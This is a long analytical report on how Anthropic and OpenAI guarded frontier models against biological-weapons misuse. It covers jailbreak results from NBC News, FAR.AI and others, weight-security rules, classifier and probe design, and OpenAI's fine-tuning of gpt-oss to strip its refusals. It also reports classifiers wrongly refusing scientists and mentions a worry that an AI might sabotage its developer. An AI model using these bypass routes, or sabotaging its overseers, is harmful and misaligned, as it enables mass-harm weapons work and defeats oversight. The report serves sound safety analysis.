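The technology press treated the results as a failure by OpenAI. In *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, Abdullahi (2025) described a "worrying gap" between the company's safety goals and how its models performed. That criticism is fair for the smaller and older models, but the jailbreak failed on OpenAI's main model, which the company had placed under the elevated safeguards.

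NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI, which in August had invited reports of vulnerabilities. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm breaks the company's rules, that repeat offenders might lose their accounts, and that OpenAI constantly refines its models. The jailbreak still appeared to work in several of the models when NBC News published, so the journalists kept the prompt secret.

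Technical difficulty does not always explain this kind of delay. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. NBC News did tell OpenAI about the flaw, but OpenAI apparently did not fix it everywhere before publication.

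### When users can reach a less protected model

The result for GPT-5-mini matters most for ordinary ChatGPT users because ChatGPT switched them to that model automatically when they reached a message limit. The limit was ten messages every five hours for free users and 160 every three hours for Plus subscribers. Someone who failed to jailbreak GPT-5 could therefore reach a more vulnerable model on the same website within minutes.

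A company's safeguards are only as strong as those on its least protected model that is capable enough to help a novice. Getting past GPT-5-mini's refusals would matter much less if the model had too little knowledge of biology to provide that help, as was the case with earlier models. But if it was nearly as capable as GPT-5, the larger model's strong refusals would offer little protection. NBC News did not test how capable GPT-5-mini was in biology.

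It is also unclear which safeguards covered the model, because "GPT-5-mini" could refer to more than one of OpenAI's small models. If NBC News used gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's two biological monitors should have checked its answers about biological weapons. But NBC News gave only one success rate, 49 per cent, for all subjects, so we can't tell how many biological answers the monitors missed, if any.

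If it was that version, the result also shows that OpenAI's fixed set of older prompts from expert red-teamers was a poor guide to how the models would handle this new attack. On those prompts, gpt-5-thinking-mini had done slightly better than the larger model, but it did much worse against NBC News's jailbreak.

Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety measures, told NBC News that another equally powerful model without such guardrails would inevitably appear. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed more than a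 hundredfold.

### Reports of real misuse

The tests above were all deliberate attempts to find flaws. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. This report is more worrying because its information came from inside OpenAI and concerned actual users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's employees had kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release.

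It is still unclear whether anyone got past the elevated safeguards, and some secondary accounts sound more certain than the evidence allows. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the instructions as "detailed and accurate", but the employees had reportedly commented on how easy they were to follow, not on whether they would work.

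### The claims compared

| Claim | Target | Subject | Did elevated safeguards apply? | Who checked the answers? | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, release day | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical weapon | ASL-3 model, but classifiers aimed only at biology | No outside checker named | Out of scope, according to an apparent employee |
| FAR.AI, later work | Anthropic's biological classifiers | Biology | Yes | No outside checker named | Patched, apparently according to FAR.AI |
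| FAR.AI, with OpenAI | GPT-5 before release | CBRN weapons | Yes | No outside checker named | Fixed before release, according to FAR.AI |
| Independent tester | Claude Opus 4 | Six subjects; no answer on anthrax | For anthrax only | A language model | None known; the tester had informed Anthropic |
| NeuralTrust and Tenable | GPT-5 | Incendiary weapon | No | No outside checker named | General statement about improving safeguards |
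| SPLX | GPT-5 | General security and safety | No biological result reported | No outside checker named | Same general statement |
| NBC News | GPT-5 | Several kinds of harm | Yes, for biology | No harmful answers to check | Not needed |
| NBC News | GPT-5-mini | Several kinds of harm | Unclear | No expert review reported | Pointed to its rules and continuing improvements |
| NBC News | o4-mini | Several kinds of harm | No | No expert review reported | Same reply |
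| NBC News | gpt-oss models | Several kinds of harm | No | One expert read ten answers | Same reply |
| Wall Street Journal, via The Decoder | ChatGPT, model unclear | Biological weapons and poisons | Unclear | OpenAI employees | Suspended the accounts |

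## Did the companies keep to their own rules, and who could check?

No outsider has shown that either company broke the rules in force when it released its model. But Anthropic dropped one commitment and narrowed another in the eight weeks before it launched Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published so little about how it protected ChatGPT agent's weights that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met its own standard. Each company's own leaders made the final decision.

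### How Anthropic protected the weights

Anthropic's other safeguards all depend on nobody stealing the model's weights. In its launch report, Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, and described several of them.

One safeguard for the model weights is two-party control. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account should therefore still need a second person's approval to reach the weights.

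Anthropic's computers also run only programs on an approved list (an allowlist). This stops many harmful programs that an employee might open by mistake, though Anthropic claimed only that it blocks "less sophisticated malware".

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, so a low limit makes copying them slow:

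time = size of the weights in bits / bits allowed out per second

Anthropic did not publish the size of the weights or the limit on transfer speed. As a hypothetical example, if the weights took up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the limit were 10 megabits a second, copying them would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
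| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |

The delay gives security staff more time to notice the theft. If they had a 30 per cent chance of spotting it on any given day, a thief would have about a 4 per cent chance of copying data for nine days undetected.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, its limits on outgoing data were not yet low enough to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult. It called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to reach that level "over time". Until then, their main benefit was forcing the company to work out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

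Anthropic did not try to protect the model's weights from state hackers who target the company specifically, or from about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can attack through software flaws nobody else knows about. It reasoned that the model would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. That makes sense if the thieves keep the weights to themselves, but they could sell or publish them, and the novices whom ASL-3 is meant to stop might then get them.

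The standard also expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or related tasks. Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, just within that range, and said this fulfilled its commitment. The figure depends on which jobs count as "security-adjacent". A year earlier, the company had put the share at around 8 per cent. The number of security staff may still have grown, but more slowly than the rest of the company.

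Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also held several general security certifications, some of which required audits. But the standard required only plans to audit the finished controls, so Anthropic could meet it before anyone outside the company had checked that the controls worked. Anthropic's list of future improvements included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which suggests some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

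### The insider footnote

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed which of its own employees the security standard had to guard against. This was the latest of several changes to the list of attackers:

| Policy version | Outside attackers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed, and states should face "significant expense" | General insider-threat controls |
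| 2.1, March 2025 | States that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" are out of scope |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Anyone with access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it, is out of scope, as are state-compromised insiders |

Anthropic says it promised controls against "most insider risk" in the March version. In the May version, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. It defined "sophisticated" insiders as people with that access, regardless of skill.

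Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was most concerned about biological threats in which large numbers of people use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft. It argued that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, but for those Anthropic worried mainly that the AI itself would sabotage the company.

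The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could access them. The exception is large if the phrase covers most technical staff.

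Greenblatt's objection about outside attackers is more serious. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defences could not stop an employee with access, they might not stop a criminal using that employee's account, even though the standard still covered organised cybercrime. Two-party control partly addresses this, because one account should not be enough. But the control applies to the same people the new footnote excludes, so Anthropic no longer had to show that the control would stop them.

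The company's argument about numbers is also weaker than it looks, because a single employee who publishes the weights can give many people an unguarded model, just as a universal jailbreak can. Having few employees with access makes a leak less likely but no less harmful.

The timing made it unclear whether Anthropic had followed its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its defences met only the new wording, it would have broken its rules for a time. Greenblatt acknowledged other possibilities, such as temporary measures that met the stricter standard but cost too much to keep. The policy allowed such measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's launch report does not give the date of its decision, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation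 is right.

Anthropic openly published the old and new versions and gave its reasons, though it described the amendment on its website as a "minor revision". In its launch announcement, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, the group it had just excluded. Greenblatt thanked the company for its page of updates and did not think weaker security for Opus 4 was a very big deal in itself. The main complaint was that outsiders had to take so much on trust.

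### The promise to define ASL-4

On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning a different commitment. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, he cited Anthropic's promise, in the first version of the policy, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Such a promise stops a company from building a powerful model first and then writing rules that the model can pass.

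Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. It disclosed the withdrawal in its changelog, arguing that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new commitment but not the old one.

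An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that, since a revision in October 2024, the term "ASL" had described only safeguards, rather than both models and safeguards. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4.

Whether this answers the complaint depends on what it means to define ASL-4:

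| Part of the definition | Position when Anthropic released Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| The abilities that would require it | Defined, including substantial help to state weapons programmes |
| Tests for those abilities | Anthropic had tested Opus 4 and concluded that it did not need ASL-4, but the 2023 policy had promised to define the tests before training an ASL-3 model |
| The protections themselves | Mostly left for "a future update" |

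Anthropic had therefore defined part of ASL-4, as it claimed, but Lovely was right that it had not done everything it originally promised. Explaining its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic said it had "intentionally" left ASL-4 and later levels "largely undefined" because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That difficulty was a good reason not to make the promise, but Anthropic's explanation also supports Lovely's claim that the company did not fully keep it.

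Anthropic could also argue that it never reached ASL-3, since it applied the protections to Opus 4 only as a precaution. A commenter raised this possibility under a copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This defence is weak because the policy required Anthropic to treat a model whose status was in doubt as though it had crossed the threshold. In the same discussion, Lovely called the change to the insider rule the more significant retreat.

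The change to the insider rule weakened a standard that applied to Opus 4, while the missing ASL-4 protections would have mattered only for a more dangerous model. But both cases show that Anthropic could follow its current policy without keeping the promises it had made in earlier versions.

### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI's framework also required stronger security for a High model, but the company published much less about it. The AI Lab Watch post described the security section of the ChatGPT agent system card as "one vacuous paragraph". OpenAI wrote that it had activated the "associated safeguards" for a High model but did not make clear whether these included security. According to the post, OpenAI probably believed that it met its security standard, but the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved this even if OpenAI had claimed it explicitly.

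This makes the two companies difficult to compare. Critics could attack Anthropic's insider rule because Anthropic had published the rule, the change to it and the reason for the change. OpenAI attracted fewer specific complaints about its security partly because it gave critics less to examine, so the number of complaints does not show which company's model weights were safer.

The AI Lab Watch post was more positive about OpenAI's protections against misuse. It called the model's training and the monitor "moderately robust" and credited OpenAI with reporting the results of outside testing. But OpenAI had fixed the flaws that testers found, so nobody could tell how hard it would be to find the next one. The post also complained that OpenAI had not explained which scores on its capability tests would have worried it. It rated the work on ChatGPT agent as about as good as Google DeepMind's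 and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's review, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, was even more favourable. In it, Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had definite evidence of danger, publishing a detailed system card, bringing in outside testers and planning to keep monitoring after release. Teran also approved of OpenAI's meeting that July with government researchers and non-profits on biological defence.

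Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access without hindering their work, and how quickly it would detect and stop an attacker. Whether the safeguards work depends mostly on these points, so the review is better read as approval of OpenAI's approach than as evidence that it succeeded.

The review also relied heavily on OpenAI's account. Teran wrote that the company had "discovered" how long an attacker would need the model, but this was only OpenAI's estimate. Teran did not discuss the security of the weights.

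The two reviews conflict less than their tone suggests. Teran mostly compared OpenAI with other developers, and AI Lab Watch also placed it near the top by that measure. But AI Lab Watch also examined whether OpenAI had shown that it met its own requirements, and found that it had not done so for security.

### Writing the rules and judging the results

Both companies wrote their own standards, interpreted them, and judged whether they had met them. At Anthropic, staff first wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections were sufficient. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then made the "ultimate determination". Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company followed the judgement of either of them.

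In October 2024, Anthropic replaced many specific requirements in its policy with general aims. The 2023 version had promised "maximum jailbreak response times", while later versions required only that Anthropic fix jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the revision, complained that the process "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide". It accepted that details are hard to set years in advance, but argued that this made the checking procedure more important and that strong outside auditing would have been better.

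Anthropic did have some internal checks. Anthropic promised to:

- send each decision to release an ASL-3 model, with the full report behind it, to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead;
- let staff report possible breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation;
- show summaries of the reports to ordinary staff, and nearly complete versions to a smaller group;
- tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection;
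- commission an outside review about once a year.

The outside review would have settled few of the disputes described here, because it covered whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". For example, a reviewer could confirm that the right people had received a Safeguards Report without judging whether its argument was sound.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company accountable, and the board had to consult it about changes to the policy. Lovely reported that the Trust was behind schedule in one of its main tasks. It was due to have appointed three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total. Anthropic had not answered his question about this when he published.

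Self-assessment can still turn up failings. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk.

Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that short deadlines had led to rushed and poorer testing, which is plausible. But when a company can relax a requirement it has missed, outsiders have trouble telling whether the change was sensible or just convenient. The insider footnote raised a more serious version of the same problem.

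A company's self-assessment can also be wrong because the company doesn't know what is happening in its own systems. Anthropic did not know that its biological classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, so even a candid report during that time would have been wrong. An outside auditor would have needed to test the systems as well as read the company's documents to find such a gap.

OpenAI's arrangement had the same basic weakness, since everyone who recommended, made or oversaw its decisions belonged to the company.

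### When secrecy is justified

The companies had good reasons not to publish everything. A full account of the biological threat scenarios would show readers which steps are hardest and where a model could help most. Anthropic kept a list of specific abilities that concerned it and planned to share it with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, but not with the public. Details of the classifiers could show attackers which questions get through, and details of the security controls could help someone steal the model.

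This justifies keeping some information from the public, but not from every outsider. The British and American government testers saw confidential details of the misuse safeguards, apparently without causing harm. A trusted auditor could inspect how well each company protects its model weights in the same way and publish a short verdict. Neither company reported that the government testers had checked this.

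Secrecy does not justify every omission. OpenAI could have said whether it believed it met its High security standard, since a yes or no would not help a thief. Anthropic could probably have given the rough share of its employees who could request access to the weights, which would have shown how much the new footnote excluded. Because a company can withhold harmless facts along with dangerous ones, readers cannot tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

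A company can also publish a prediction that events could prove wrong, without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic published one about public jailbreaks but none about the security of its model weights.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its goals, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports are due every three to six months. They cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models, as well as internal models that it thinks pose significant extra risks.

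This lets outsiders check more, and more often, than reports published only with new models. The February 2026 report let readers compare the jailbreak forecast with what Anthropic said had happened. But some of the new promises are softer. GovAI noted that Anthropic does not regard the goals in its roadmap as hard commitments, although the company accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

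The rewrite also made external review a formal part of the policy. Anthropic included sections on redactions and on how it chooses reviewers, when reviews take place, what reviewers can see and what they must cover. According to Anthropic, these sections remain in the version that took effect in July 2026.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This improves on the 2025 arrangement because the review covers the company's assessment of risk, and its managers no longer have sole control over who carries it out. However, Anthropic wrote this rule for itself and can change it, and the rule's value depends on how independent the Trust is and how often it uses the power.

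New laws have made it harder for companies to ignore some of these promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact information to protect security or trade secrets, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

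The law lets developers write their own standards and does not require an outside audit. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic did this when it narrowed the insider rule in 2025, so the law would not have prevented that change. But if Anthropic had broken the stricter version while it was in force, the law would have given the attorney general grounds to investigate.

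The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, regardless of what the companies have promised. It also lets the European Commission demand internal documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model.

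## What did hosting let the companies do after release?

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep changing the safeguards on these models after release because every question passed through servers that ran their software. They could block answers, review past conversations, close accounts, fix a weakness for all users at once, and turn safeguards off for people they trusted. Anthropic described some of this work in detail. OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from system cards, which it writes when it releases a model, so they describe tests more than how the safeguards worked over months of use.

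### Plans and results

| Action | Plan at launch | What became known later |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking answers | Both companies checked conversations as they happened | Anthropic changed its classifiers repeatedly, and found that they had been off for contractors |
| Watching traffic | Anthropic would measure breaches and false positives; OpenAI would combine automated scans with human review | Anthropic scaled its monitoring back; OpenAI employees found harmful answers, according to press reports |
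| Banning accounts | OpenAI would ban dangerous users and inform the police in extreme cases | OpenAI suspended accounts but did not report them, according to press reports |
| Patching | Anthropic expected many repairs to take one to ten days; OpenAI set up a team for them | Anthropic fixed nearly all the jailbreaks it knew of, but more slowly than it had hoped |
| Exempting vetted users | Anthropic had a vetting process; OpenAI was building one | Anthropic exempted thousands of users; OpenAI released a separate model for biology |

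Hosting helps most with patching. When Anthropic deploys a new classifier, it applies to everyone, including attackers, who can't keep using the old one, whereas a patch to ordinary software protects only the people who install it. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it had fixed every jailbreak it had learned of through its bounty and outside testers except the most recent, which it was still working on.

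Anthropic also kept offering a bounty for jailbreaks. The program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The top reward was $45,000 according to the report, though the company's bounty page listed $35,000 a month later. Before making a significant change to the classifiers, Anthropic generally ran a separate bounty on the new version. This is more demanding than a single round of testing before launch. But the company did not say when it found and fixed each jailbreak, so outsiders cannot tell how long any of them worked. The AI Security Institute's 2026 work on automating such attacks suggests that companies will need to fix jailbreaks faster.

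There is less evidence about the other four actions. Anthropic had planned to measure the rates of breaches and false positives through offline monitoring, but its February report did not give them. Neither company is known to have published a count of accounts banned for biological misuse, although OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent depended heavily on bans.

Exemptions grew, and Anthropic expected to grant more. In November 2025 it began to consider whether an applicant's own activities could substantially increase the overall risk, in addition to checking that the organisation was genuine and secure. The exemption for US government users with security clearances has no fixed limit on the number of users. Anthropic noted that millions of people hold such clearances and said it was willing to serve as many authorised users as it had capacity for. These users work on isolated government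 networks, which makes misuse harder, but Anthropic's own classifiers do not guard against it there.

### A gap that the checks missed

A company can guard every conversation only if it knows everywhere its model is running. Anthropic's models ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own service. At launch, Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of these platforms and test whether the safeguards worked consistently across them. By February 2026, it was regularly sending identical prompts to all three and comparing what each one blocked.

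These checks did not reveal that the classifiers were off on the platforms for contractors. The gap had already lasted about nine months when Anthropic described its checks in the February report, and it continued until April. Anthropic was testing whether the safeguards worked the same way in the places it had thought to compare, but it also needed to look for other places where people could reach the model.

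The gap makes Anthropic's launch forecast harder to judge. The company knew of no day since launch when a strong public jailbreak had been available, but it had said it would treat an outage of the output classifiers as worse than such a jailbreak. By that standard, the forecast held for the general public but failed badly for the contractors.

When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

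Outsiders learned of this because Anthropic chose to publish it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) admitted to having been sceptical of such reports at first, and found some of the August report's disclosures "rather alarming" but was glad to have them. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, and was reassured provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst of them, which readers cannot check. OpenAI may or may not have had similar gaps, and its system cards would not necessarily show whether it did.

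### What the guards cost

Guarding a hosted model takes computing power, because another model has to read the conversation. It also leaves some users without answers. Both problems affect safety, because a company has a reason to weaken safeguards that are expensive or annoy users.

Cunningham and colleagues measured these costs for the four generations of classifiers that they had tested against bounty hunters. The first row sets the standard for computing cost:

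| Classifiers | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers, the cheaper one screening first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's internal signals, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together made the guard stronger but half as expensive again. The next system reduced the cost by using a small classifier to decide which conversations deserved a closer look. The small one cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the cost was therefore roughly:

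1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43

Newer models and more efficient software brought further savings. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable, because a flagged conversation went to the second classifier instead of being refused.

The last system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model produces each token, it calculates a large set of internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

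p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. Using Google's Gemma 3 models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

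A probe that scored each token in isolation might block an answer because of one odd word, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also concentrated the training on the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it would not learn to flag a harmless opening just because the rest of the answer was harmful.

When the probe becomes suspicious, the system calls in a separate classifier and combines the two scores:

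final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. It requires the company to run the model itself, because someone with the weights could run the model without the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, running it alongside the existing system without affecting what users saw. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe would have sent about 5,500 to the second classifier, and the system would have refused about 50.

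Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* put the extra computing cost of the new system at about 1 per cent of the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 prototype. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5 per cent of the prototype's figure is about 0.8 per cent.

Most of the fall in refusals came before the new methods. Cunningham and colleagues compared their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues had reported a year earlier, about a sevenfold reduction. But their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent. The final system used much less compute than the two before it, but refused more than either.

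The bounty results also don't show that the final system was harder to beat than its predecessor. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours. At the rate per request they achieved against the two-classifier system, they would still have had about an even chance of finding one or none. The evidence suggests that Anthropic cut the cost of running its guards by about seven-eighths without making them noticeably weaker.

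### Who bears the false positives?

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how often biologists are refused, because most people who use Claude never ask about viruses. If 1 per cent of traffic concerned biology and all the refusals were in that traffic, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean a rate of 5 per cent for biology, and the rate for virologists could be higher. Some of those refusals would be correct, since the figure counts everything the system stops.

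Two results suggest that scientists bear much of the burden. In 2025, one of Anthropic's repaired classifiers wrongly blocked more than a fifth of a set of graduate-level biology questions. Later work by Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers it was compared with. The second classifier can overrule some of those flags, but they did not publish a refusal rate for working biologists.

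No public tally of biologists' complaints has appeared, although OpenAI's executives reportedly worried about blocking health researchers. Anthropic expected to learn about false positives from users' feedback, and scientists whose work suffered could apply for an exemption. But at launch Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations with which it had "an established relationship", which favoured pharmaceutical companies over doctoral students.

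The potential harm to research also limits how far the safeguards can expand. ASL-3 concerns known kinds of weapons. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considered extending the classifiers to everything that might help a well-funded team design a new kind, but decided not to yet. A filter that broad could slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and the company was unsure whether any version would do more good than harm.

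### The model that OpenAI gave away

In August 2025, the month it released GPT-5, OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI cannot take any of the actions described above with these models. It cannot see what people ask them, ban users, or recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous.

OpenAI therefore could not rely on safeguards for these models and had to argue, as it had for its earlier releases, that they were too weak to be dangerous. This required testing how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to be as harmful as possible.

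The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, relevant data, and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model further to remove its refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and performed as well as before on general tests. Next, they used OpenAI's best methods to train it to do better at biology with access to a web browser.

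The effect was largest where the released model had been refusing. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long written questions, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while the altered version beat human experts. The altered version still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability. Another open-weight model also already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release would give attackers little they did not already have.

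The first reason depends on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and worse on the rest. On SecureBio's question sets, however, Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model and gpt-5-thinking both performed about as well as o3 on average, and OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High that same month. OpenAI could answer that it classified GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for later updates, and that it considered other evidence too. Still, it applied extra caution to GPT-5, which it could patch after release, while accepting a similar result for a model it could not patch.

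The second reason is sound for a single release, but it becomes risky if every developer compares its model with the best one already available. Each can then release something slightly better, and the total increase may be large. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison extra weight because of "the lack of meaningful post-release interventions" for open weights. That lack is also a reason for a wider margin of safety, since later attackers may have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

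The comparison may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. OpenAI's researchers gave the harmful training only to their own model and compared it with rival models as their developers released them. The rivals could probably have scored higher with the same training.

The study also casts doubt on one of the protections. OpenAI had removed harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Wallace and colleagues tested the second measure by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, after removing the refusals of both. They found no substantial difference on biology, so the halving did not noticeably reduce the model's biological knowledge. Filtering out more of the data, or more carefully chosen parts of it, might still work.

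Anthropic's rules would have made it very hard to publish Opus 4's weights. Anthropic warned in a footnote that ASL-3 red-teaming might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a model with published weights. The warning also applies to a hosted model if untrusted users can retrain it without supervision.

Anthropic has since removed some dangerous material from its training data, but it acknowledged in the February 2026 report that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this too.

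### What if another model will answer?

Safeguards on Opus 4 or GPT-5 can prevent only the harm that an attacker could not do with another model. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, the attacker will use it, so the protection shrinks as unguarded models catch up.

By that measure, the gap in 2025 was already fairly small, at least on question sets. With a web browser, DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, scored about 3 to 5 points below the altered gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests. Since the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and o3 about as well as gpt-5-thinking, someone locked out of GPT-5 could have downloaded a model that answered virology questions nearly as well. These tests do not measure how well a model can guide someone through months of work, where the hosted models may have had a larger lead.

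Other companies' hosted models were also an option. In July 2025 the AI Lab Watch post rated Google DeepMind's work on biological misuse about as highly as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and ranked every other developer lower, which would include Elon Musk's xAI. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok both refused when NBC News tried its jailbreak on them that autumn. But in 2026 FAR.AI put far more effort into attacking four leading models. It jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but found no universal jailbreak for the Anthropic and OpenAI models within its price range. A good plan for biological risk did not ensure that a company's model was hard to jailbreak.

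Anthropic itself offers models without the biological classifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, was still under ASL-2 in February 2026. It scored 0.76 on the first of the two long virology tasks, close to the 0.83 scored in the original tests by Opus 4, the first model to need the stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 in those tests, and Anthropic's threshold for needing ASL-3 was 0.80. Haiku 4.5 still has refusal training and may be weaker than Opus 4 in other ways.

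The nearest evidence on open models in 2026 concerns cybersecurity. After someone reported a jailbreak that made Claude Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that many less capable models could find the same ones, including Kimi K2.7, from a family of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak mattered little, and the result does not carry over directly to biology. But it shows how safeguards on the strongest model can fail to prevent a task that weaker models can also do.

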